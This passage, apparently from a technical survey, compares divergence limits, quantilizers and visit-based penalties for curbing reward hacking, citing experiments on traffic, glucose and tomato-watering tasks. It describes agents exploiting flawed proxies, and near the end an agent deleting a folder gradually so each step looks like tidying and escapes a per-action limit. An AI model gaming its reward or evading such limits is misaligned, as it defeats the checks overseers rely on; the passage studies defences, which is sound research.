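Best-of-n has trouble reaching this level because drawing more samples makes a good answer more likely to appear but also gives the reward model more chances to err. Best-of-n can multiply a probability by up to n, so it can multiply the mean squared error by up to n, and the average error of the chosen answer can be as large as √n × ε. With ε = 0.01 and n = 10,000, that covers the whole reward scale. Even with the best n, the bound on the shortfall is about (coverage × ε²)^(1/3), leaving out constants and logarithms. Here that is 0.17, compared with 0.07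 for the method that Huang and colleagues propose.

The InferenceTimePessimism method uses a chi-squared penalty of strength β. It draws N answers and finds a threshold λ at which the average of max(0, (reward − λ)/β) is 1. It then goes through the answers, accepts each with a probability proportional to how far its reward exceeds λ, and returns the first one it accepts. As N grows, the probability of returning a given answer approaches its reference probability multiplied by (reward − λ)/β, or by zero if its reward is below λ. For rewards between 0 and 1, this multiplier is at most about 1/β, whereas under a KL penalty it can be as large as e^(1/β). With β = 0.01, these limits are about 100 and 10⁴³.

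A small example shows the difference. Suppose 2% of the reference's answers are good, with a true reward and a proxy reward of 0.5. One answer in 10,000 has a true reward of 0 but a proxy reward of 1. The rest have 0 for both. The coverage is again 50, and ε is 0.01.

| Method | Good answer | Answer that fools the reward model | Other worthless answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-263 (the best n) | 97% | 3% | 0.5% |
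| Best-of-8,192 | 44% | 56% | 0% |
| KL penalty, β = 0.109 (the best β) | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Chi-squared penalty, β = 0.01 | 99% | 1% | 0% |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 99% | 1% | 0% |

The KL penalty does badly because the fooling answer scores twice as much as a good one. If the penalty lets good answers gain a factor of 100 over the other worthless ones, the fooling answer gains a factor of 100² = 10,000. Under the chi-squared penalty, it gains only about twice as much as a good answer. Drawing more samples does not change the chi-squared result, but weakening the penalty does, and with β below 0.00005 the method returns only the fooling answer.

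Huang and colleagues compared their method with best-of-n using 8,192 samples per question. The table shows some of the changes in accuracy relative to the language model's unselected answers.

| Language model and task | Reward model | Best-of-8,192 | Chi-squared method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, school mathematics | OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | −12.1% | +4.2% |
| Mistral-7B, advanced mathematics | OASST | −20.1% | +10.3% |
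| Phi-3-Mini, school mathematics | OASST | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Mistral-7B, school mathematics | ARMO-RM (a larger model) | +63.7% | +53.2% |

The chi-squared method helped most with the weakest reward model and sometimes did worse than best-of-n with a better one. Many of the differences in the full results were not statistically significant, and the comparison favoured the chi-squared method because the researchers picked its best β but left n at 8,192. With a well-chosen n, the two methods performed about equally. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the tasks having answers that are either right or wrong. In that case, the ideal policy's largest ratio equals its average ratio, and their theory predicts that best-of-n does nearly as well as any method can.

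In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) choose which measure to limit for each prompt, moving from KL toward chi-squared when many answers score near the top. They call this a heavy tail, though their rewards are bounded. They report better results than fixed methods on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and human preferences. Gui and colleagues did not test this method, but their results give a reason for caution. In their data, the spread of the top scores was worse than chance at predicting where a smaller n would help. The correctness of a sample of top-scoring answers predicted this very well, but so did the reward model's ordinary accuracy at ranking answers.

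### Limit or reference

The table below repeats the earlier calculation for references that take the harmful action more often. It gives the highest probability that each limit allows.

| Reference probability of the harmful action | Largest ratio ≤ 1,000 | Average squared ratio ≤ 1,000 | KL ≤ 6.9 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 36.5% |
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | 3.2% | 55% |
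| 1 in 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

For a one-in-a-billion action, changing the type of limit has a far larger effect than making the reference a thousand times worse while keeping a KL limit. For a one-in-1,000 action, all three limits fail and only a better reference helps. A strict limit also makes the choice of reference more important. Making the reference a thousand times better reduces risk a thousandfold under the limit on the largest ratio, but by much less under a KL limit. *What's in a ball?* (2015) makes a similar point about statistical models. Around some heavy-tailed models, even a small KL limit allows distributions so extreme that they have no average.

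A strict limit restricts excellent rare actions as well as harmful ones. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that divergence penalties reach near-optimal true reward only if the reference or the proxy is already good enough. Improving the proxy can matter more than the choice of reference or measure. In Huang and colleagues' school mathematics test with Mistral-7B, replacing the weakest reward model with a 3-billion-parameter one raised the chi-squared method's gain from 4.2% to 57.3%.

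In the closest existing experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model with Rényi penalties of orders 1 to 10, always against the same reference. They made the proxy's tail heavier by raising its scores to the 6th, 8th or 10th power while keeping their signs and order, and used a stronger reward model to stand in for true reward. Under order 1, which is KL divergence, the stronger model's scores rose and then collapsed. Under orders 2 to 10, they usually rose and levelled off. However, every run used the same penalty coefficient, and a higher-order divergence is never smaller than a lower-order one. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from a larger penalty overall rather than from the extra weight that higher orders give to large ratios.

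A decisive experiment would test every combination of several references and all three limits, on a task where a computer can check the true reward. Researchers would first tune each limit to reach the same true reward with an accurate proxy. They would then add a flaw to the proxy that gives a very high score to one worthless response, and retrain without changing the limits. Repeating this with rarer and more common worthless responses would show how much true reward each combination loses. If the calculations above are right, the choice of limit will account for most of the loss when the response is extremely rare under every reference, and the choice of reference will account for most of it once some references produce the response as often as one time in 1,000.

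## Whether the reference covers single actions or whole courses of action

When an agent acts many times, small departures from its reference at each step can add up to a very large one. Designers therefore have to choose whether a limit applies to each action, the situations the agent reaches, or everything it does from start to finish.

Suppose people skip a daily pill on 10% of days, at random. An agent takes over the decision, and its proxy counts every skipped pill as money saved. If the agent quantilizes each day's choice with q = 0.1, it always skips. A skip on any one day is only ten times as likely as it was with people. But people would skip ten days in a row only once in ten billion ten-day periods, and the agent is certain to. If the agent instead quantilizes the whole ten-day plan once with q = 0.1, no plan becomes more than ten times as likely. The chance of ten skips is then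 one in a billion, and the agent skips 2.85 pills on average, compared with 1 for people.

The difference arises because likelihood ratios multiply from one step to the next. To quantilize every day and keep the ratio for the whole period at 10, the agent would need q = 0.79 for ten days and q = 0.998 for a thousand, which would make each decision in the thousand-day case almost pure imitation of the reference.

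### Independent decisions

Taylor considered a series of independent decisions in which both proxy utility and hidden cost add up from one decision to the next. The single-decision guarantee then holds for each decision separately, and adding up the bounds gives

total expected hidden cost ≤ (1/q) × the reference's total expected hidden cost,

however long the series is. Quantilizing each action is safe enough in this case, if a tenfold increase in cost is acceptable.

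The result requires that the harm from each choice does not depend on earlier choices. If every skipped pill does one unit of harm, people do 1 unit on average over ten days and the daily quantilizer does 10. If single skips are harmless but ten in a row do a million units of harm, people do 0.0001 units on average and the daily quantilizer does a million. The assumption is reasonable for an agent that processes unrelated insurance claims, but not for one that manages a patient's medicine.

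### Kosoy's version for visited states

Kosoy extended quantilizing to tasks in which actions affect what happens later. The setting is a Markov decision process, in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action. Each state has a known reward and a hidden cost, which is never negative. Designers know only that the hidden cost averages at most k over the states that the reference policy visits.

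As in the single-decision case, the worst possibility is that all the hidden cost is in one state, the one whose visits the agent has multiplied most. So

guaranteed true reward = average reward − k × largest visit ratio,

where a state's visit ratio is the share of time the agent spends there divided by the share the reference spends there. Later steps can count for less in both shares. If the agent enters a state that the reference never visits, there is no guarantee. Kosoy calls a policy quantilal if it maximises this guarantee.

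Suppose a robot spends each day in one of four rooms. Under the reference policy, it spends 50% of days in the hall (reward 0), 30% in the kitchen (3), 15% in the workshop (4) and 5% in the laboratory (10). The laboratory door jams on half of all attempts, and when it does, the robot spends the day in the hall. The table gives the guarantees for k = 0.2.

| Policy | Average reward | Largest visit ratio | Guaranteed true reward |
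|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the reference | 2.0 | 1 | 1.8 |
| Always go to the kitchen | 3.0 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| Always go to the workshop | 4.0 | 6.7 | 2.7 |
| Always try the laboratory | 5.0 | 10 | 3.0 |
| Try the laboratory 40% of the time, otherwise the workshop | 4.4 | 4 | 3.6 |

The last policy is the best one, but it doesn't match the top quarter of the reference's days, which would be 20% laboratory, 60% workshop and 20% kitchen. No policy can produce that mixture, because for each successful attempt to reach the laboratory, an average of one fails and ends in the hall. The best policy instead spends 20% of days in the hall, the worst room, and never enters the kitchen. An ordinary quantilizer can give its options any probabilities, whereas an agent in a Markov decision process is limited to the visits that some policy would produce.

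The robot also has to randomise, because any fixed choice sends it to one room so often that the possible hidden cost becomes large. An agent that only maximises reward can always do as well with a fixed choice in each state as by randomising.

Kosoy (2018), in *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, proved that a computer can still find an exact solution in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The proof assumes that each step counts for a fixed fraction of the one before. The program also needs a list of all the states, and thirty yes-or-no features are enough to give about a billion of them. Kosoy left unknown environments and continuous states to later work.

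### A definition of reward hacking

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, also limit visits, but they start from how well the proxy tracks the true reward. They count a reward as a proxy only if it has a positive correlation, r, with the true reward over the states and actions that a reference policy visits. They define reward hacking as occurring when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

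Both parts of this definition depend on the reference. In the traffic example, average speed is a good proxy for short journeys when people drive normally, but not when a car blocks a slip road so that motorway traffic can move faster. If the reference policy often blocked slip roads, average speed would correlate less with short journeys. The same policy can also count as reward hacking against a good reference and as an improvement on a poor one.

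They prove a lower bound for any policy that never takes an action in a state where the reference would never take it. If both gains are in standard deviations under the reference,

gain in true reward ≥ (gain in proxy reward − √(1 − r²) × √χ²) ÷ r,

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' visits. With r = 0.8 and χ² = 4, the amount subtracted is 1.2. A proxy gain of 2 then guarantees a true gain of 1, but a proxy gain of 1 guarantees nothing, and the true reward may fall.

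The largest possible proxy gain is √χ², which is 2 here, so the agent must achieve at least 60% of that before the bound rules out reward hacking. With r = 0.3, it must achieve 95%. Laidlaw and colleagues also show that, for every r between 0 and 1, there are cases where a better policy exists but the bound never rises above zero.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) derives the worst case over all true rewards with the same correlation to the proxy. In the example with r = 0.8, this raises the guaranteed gain from 1 to 1.6 when the proxy gain is 2. Both guarantees still reach zero at a proxy gain of 1.2, so the improved bound doesn't make more policies provably safe.

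### Why small changes in action can matter

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that penalising the average change in action probabilities cannot give a similar guarantee. This holds for a broad family of divergences, including KL and chi-squared, and for any way of scaling the penalty.

In their counterexample, an agent has a small chance at each step of taking an irreversible action that the proxy wrongly favours. Suppose the chance is 1% under the reference, and each step counts 1% less than the one before. Under the reference, the agent then spends about half its time, weighted this way, in the bad state that follows. Doubling the chance to 2% raises the share to about two-thirds, but adds only 0.004 nats of KL divergence to each step before the irreversible action. If both chances and the discount are a hundred times smaller, the share rises by the same amount, while the divergence per step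 is about a hundred times smaller.

Averaging over steps causes much of the trouble here. The total divergence over the run is about 0.13 nats in both versions, so a limit on the total would be equally strict in both. Cohen and colleagues, for example, limited the total, with budgets of 10 and 20 nats for whole conversations.

### Experiments with limits on visits

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the two kinds of limit in four simulated tasks. Each had one reference policy.

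- **Traffic.** The agent controls some of the cars joining a motorway. The true reward is short journey times and the proxy is average speed. The reference imitates a standard model of human driving.
- **Pandemic.** The agent sets the level of lockdown, and the proxy omits the political cost. The reference imitates a mixture of hand-written strategies and ones that governments used during COVID-19.
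- **Glucose.** The agent gives insulin to a simulated patient with diabetes. The true reward is the patient's health and the proxy emphasises the cost of insulin. The reference imitates a controller that the simulator's designers had tuned.
- **Tomatoes.** A robot waters plants in a small grid, but the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where every plant looks watered to it. The reference is a policy trained on the true reward, with 10% random actions added.

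The table gives the median true reward over five runs with chi-squared penalties. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose scores are in thousands.

| Task | Reference | No limit | Limit on actions | Limit on visited states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
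| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The glucose result is the clearest. Limiting actions prevented the disaster but did not improve on the reference, while limiting visits closed 86% of the gap between the reference and training on the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues explain why with the example of a policy that tends to give slightly less insulin than the reference. Its action probabilities stay close to the reference's, but the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range.

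The evidence from the other tasks is more mixed. In traffic, limiting visits had only a small advantage, and a limit on visited states that ignored actions scored −2.18, much worse than the limit on actions. In the pandemic task, the states-only limit scored −10.68, which was better than the one in the table but closed only 16% of the gap.

The table also overstates how well every method works, because the researchers used the true reward to choose each penalty's strength. In traffic, a penalty on visits a quarter as strong as the best one scored −54.35, almost as bad as no penalty. Penalties on actions failed just as abruptly when their strength changed. In the glucose task, a penalty on visits five times as strong as the best one scored −113.3, well below the reference's score. A very strong penalty should bring the agent back to the reference, so this result probably comes from errors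 in estimating visits or in training.

The experiments used only one reference per task, so they cannot show how much a better or worse reference would have changed the results. Comparing the tasks doesn't help, because their proxies and environments also differ. The theory gives a partial answer, since if the reference is close to the best possible policy and the bound is above zero, the trained policy must be at least as close. A direct test would repeat the glucose task with several controllers of different quality, keeping the proxy and the penalty the same.

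### Estimating visits

Designers can read an agent's action probabilities from its network, but they have to estimate how often it visits each state. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a second network, called a discriminator, to distinguish the agent's visits from the reference's. A perfectly trained discriminator outputs the logarithm of the ratio of the agent's visit frequency to the reference's.

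Liu and colleagues found that the original method trained the discriminator too little, so its estimates were inaccurate and the agent still visited states that the reference rarely or never reached. More training greatly reduced these visits. In the pandemic and glucose tasks, they detected no such visits under any method, but they warn that the discriminator may have missed rare events. Even with thorough training, the part of their error bound that depends on the amount of data shrinks with the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving it takes sixteen times as many.

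This is a serious weakness in a safety limit, because the largest ratios matter most and occur in states for which the reference provides the least data. Laidlaw and colleagues also had to cap the discriminator's contribution to the reward to keep training stable, which weakens the penalty on the most extreme departures.

A limit on visits can fail even when the estimates are good, as in the tests in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, where often no penalty strength worked. Suppose the desired policy gains 1 unit of proxy reward at a divergence of 4 from the reference, and the hacking policy gains 5 units at a divergence of 6. If the penalty is a fixed multiple of the divergence, the multiple must be below 0.25 for the desired policy to beat the reference, and above 2 for it to beat the hacking policy. No multiple meets both conditions, so the reference,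 the measure of departure or the proxy has to change.

### The cost of each choice

Limiting whole courses of action protects best against harm that builds up over many steps, but a reference distribution over whole courses of action is hard to learn. With five possible actions at each of ten steps, there are about 9.8 million courses of action, and a record of 1,000 people covers at most about 0.01% of them. An agent that chooses among complete plans must also predict their results before it starts. If the world is unpredictable, each plan has to specify what to do after every possible observation.

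A whole-course limit also gives up much more performance than a per-step limit. Suppose each of 100 steps adds an independent, normally distributed amount to the proxy utility, with a standard deviation of 1. Quantilizing every step with q = 0.1 gains about 175 on average, while quantilizing the whole course once gains about 18. If the proxy is accurate, giving up the difference brings no benefit.

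Limits on visits to states are a compromise, but their effect depends on what the description of a state includes. In the next table, which returns to the pills example, nothing can become more than ten times as likely as it is under the reference.

| What the limit applies to | Highest chance of ten skips in a row |
|---|---|
| Each action | 100% |
| States that record only whether the patient took today's pill | 100% |
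| States that record how many pills in a row the patient has skipped | 1 in a billion |
| The whole ten-day course | 1 in a billion |

The third row gives the same protection as the fourth with only a handful of states, but designers have to know in advance that consecutive skips matter. They would not need to know this if they recorded the patient's whole history in the state. A limit on visits would then be as strict as a limit on whole courses, and just as hard to estimate.

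### Language-model agents

For a language model that writes a single reply, it hardly matters whether designers limit actions or visits if they use KL divergence. When the whole reply counts as one action, the two limits are identical. When each token counts as an action, the state is the text so far, which only one sequence of tokens can produce. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the total KL divergence over the tokens then equals the KL divergence between visits.

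They expect the two to give different results for models that hold long conversations or use tools. An agent on a computer could delete a folder with one unusual command, or remove its files one at a time over a day so that each step looks like ordinary tidying. A limit on the average change in action probabilities might stop the first method and allow the second. If the state is the contents of the disk, a limit on state visits would apply to both, because both end with the folder missing.

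Neither Laidlaw and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues tested agents with access to email, files and payments, and success in the glucose task may not carry over to them. In a medical simulator, there is an obvious way to describe the state, such as by the patient's glucose level. For an agent with this broader access, designers would first have to decide which changes in the world should count towards the limit.
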